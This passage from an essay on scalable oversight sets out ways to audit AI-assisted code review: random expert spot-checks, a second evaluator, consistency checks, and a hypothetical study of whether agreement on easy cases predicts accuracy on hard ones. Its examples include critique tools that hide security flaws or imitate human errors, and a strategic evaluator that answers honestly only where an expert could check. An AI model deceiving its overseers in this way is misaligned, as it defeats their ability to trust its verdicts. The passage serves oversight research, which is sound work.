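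For some hard cases, the auditor can check outcomes by running the code against tests or tracking whether accepted changes later cause failures. Neither check requires anyone to judge the code itself, so the results can reveal mistakes by raters, critics and experts alike.

Tests cover only what someone thought to check, however, and a suite with no test run as an ordinary user won't reveal a missing permission check. Failures in use may take months to appear. Raters' decisions also affect which outcomes the auditor sees, because rejected changes never go into use. Unless she runs some of them in a safe environment, she will learn about bad code that raters accepted but not about good code that they rejected. Leike also points out that nobody would want to answer some questions by experiment, such as whether an agent's actions harmed a person.

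The alternative is to draw a few hard cases at random and pay for the best review available. For a long code change, two senior engineers might each spend several days on it, run their own tests and then settle their differences. That is far too expensive for every case, but the auditor doesn't need every case. These are the 95% upper bounds on the share of hard cases that assisted raters get wrong, assuming that the experts are right:

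| Randomly drawn hard cases | If all the assisted verdicts are right | If one in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 10% | 24% |
| 100 | 3% | 16% |

This bound stays at 100% however many easy cases are checked, so the first thirty hard cases do more to lower it. The bound comes from the random draw, so it doesn't depend on any theory of how skill generalizes. It holds whether the critique tool is truthful, an imitator or careless, as long as the experts can recognize a wrong verdict.

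The auditor should draw the cases after the raters have given their verdicts, so that neither the raters nor the tool can identify which changes an expert will review. If experts review 2% of long changes and assisted raters wrongly approve 150 of them, there is a 95% chance that an expert will review at least one of the 150.

Random review is a normal part of quality control. For CriticGPT, a more experienced reviewer checked a random sample of each contractor's critique comparisons (a median of 14%). McAleese and colleagues also found that they caught more problems by prioritizing tasks where a reward model scored the critique highly. An auditor can use both methods, but only the random sample gives a fair estimate of the error rate.

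A small sample gives little information about rare but serious failures. If a critique tool hides a serious security hole in one out of every thousand long changes, a random sample of a hundred has only about a 10% chance of including one. Experts also make mistakes, and if they miss the same flaw as the raters, the raters' verdict is counted as correct. On the hardest cases, even an unlimited budget may not buy a review good enough to serve as a standard.

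### A second evaluator

*Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* proposes two checks that don't need the right answers. In the first, developers train a system on AI-assisted judgments and check it with unassisted ones. In the second, they swap the two kinds of judgment.

In the first proposal, developers train their best model using AI-assisted verdicts, then score its work with a reward model trained only on unassisted human labels. If the critique tool has led assisted raters to approve code without permission checks, the reward model can't have learned that bias from its labels. The developers can run the reward model on long changes as well as short ones and send the largest disagreements to an expert.

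But the second evaluator also has to generalize from easy to hard cases. It learns from cases that people could judge, or from mistaken human verdicts on cases they couldn't, and then scores work that is harder than either. Relying on it still requires a "leap of faith" about how a model generalizes, though the model is a different one.

Leike reported discouraging evidence about that leap. In weak-to-strong experiments, researchers train a larger model on a small model's imperfect labels to see whether it can outperform the small model. The larger models often did so on language tasks, but they improved little on reward modeling, the kind of task that matters here. Leike cautions that people differ from small models, so applying these results to people is reasoning by analogy.

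If the second evaluator repeats human mistakes, its disagreement with assisted raters is hard to interpret. For example, assisted raters might correctly reject a long code change with a missing permission check, while the reward model accepts it, as most people would. The disagreement would then show that the AI help worked. Agreement can also mislead, because a critique tool that imitates people would agree with a reward model that has learned to do the same.

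Two AI evaluators may also make the same mistakes for other reasons. Shi and colleagues measured the correlation between judges' errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that two judges are wrong on exactly the same items. It was 0.60 for the two AI models and 0.41 for pairs of people and models. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though even related systems make different errors. In the CriticGPT study, critics still caught about 54% of the planted bugs in the cases where a classifier built to detect them was most confidently wrong.

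In the second proposal, developers train a system with a reward model based on human labels alone, then use the same system as an assistant and check whether people can use it to find problems in its own behaviour. The advantage is that a search can produce something a person can verify. If the assistant points to the line where a permission check should be, the rater can look at that line and doesn't have to rely on how the assistant generalizes.

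A search that finds no flaws is much weaker evidence than one that finds a flaw. The assistant is the same model as the system under examination, so it may miss its own errors or conceal them. *Confirmation bias* has already shown how an unsuccessful search can make people more confident in a wrong answer. Planting flaws can help measure how many a search misses. If people using the assistant find only 30% of the planted flaws, their failure to find any natural ones is weak evidence that there are none.

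Developers can also look for contradictions by asking a model the same question in several ways, or by comparing its verdict on a whole task with its verdicts on the parts. Some participants in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues did this on their own, resetting the conversation and asking about each answer option separately. A contradiction shows that something is wrong even if no one knows the right answer. According to *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a model that passes enough different checks must be either truthful or "an incredibly consistent liar", and each additional check makes consistent lying harder.

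### Testing the spot-check itself

None of these methods shows whether agreement on easy cases predicts accuracy on hard ones. A researcher could test this directly with many critique tools. She would assign new raters to the tools at random, measure each tool's agreement rate on easy cases, and then have the same raters judge hard cases whose answers she has hidden. The hard cases should be new, so that their answers aren't in any tool's training data.

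Imagine that she tests five tools:

| Tool | Agreement on easy cases | Rank | Accuracy on hard cases | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 1 | 71% | 3 |
| B | 97% | 2 | 80% | 1 |
| C | 96% | 3 | 62% | 5 |
| D | 95% | 4 | 75% | 2 |
| E | 94% | 5 | 66% | 4 |

For *n* tools with no ties, the researcher can calculate Spearman's rank correlation from *d*, the difference between each tool's two ranks:

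correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The differences are −2, 1, −2, 2 and 1, and their squares add up to 14, so the correlation is 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. An auditor who chose the tool with the highest agreement would get 71% accuracy on hard cases, when another tool would give 80%.

A value near 1 would mean that the spot-check is a good way to choose between tools, which would strongly support the hopeful view. The best tool might still not be good enough, since the order could be perfect while accuracy ranged only from 58% to 62%. A value near 0 would mean that the agreement rate doesn't help choose among these tools. A negative value would be worse, because the tool with the highest agreement would tend to be a bad one. That could happen if the tools that agree most with people are the ones that imitate them.

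Five tools are too few for a conclusion. If the two orders were unrelated, a correlation of 0.3 or more would still appear about a third of the time. With twenty tools, the correlation would have to reach about 0.45 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The agreement rates also need to be precise. The researcher would need roughly 3,800 separate easy cases for each tool to distinguish 98% from 97% reliably. With only a few hundred, noise would distort the ranks and push the correlation toward zero.

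The choice of tools matters just as much. If the researcher adds a terrible sixth tool, with 70% agreement and 50% accuracy on hard cases, the correlation doubles to 0.6. It rises only because the spot-check identifies a tool that nobody would have used, and the spot-check is no better at distinguishing between the first five. A fair study would report the correlation separately for tools that would pass an ordinary audit. It could also test whether other predictors, such as the share of planted flaws that raters find, do better than the agreement rate on the same tools.

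Shi and colleagues have the closest existing data, with assisted judgments, unassisted judgments and reference answers for the same items. But they tested only two forms of help, each with a different model, so a rank correlation would be meaningless. They also chose datasets on which AI models make many mistakes, so few cases are easy for both people and AI.

A strategic evaluator could go undetected even in a well-designed version of this study, because the researcher can score only hard cases whose answers somebody knows. An evaluator that gives honest verdicts whenever an expert might be able to check them would do well on both easy and hard cases, and could even raise the correlation. It could still give false verdicts on questions that no expert can settle.
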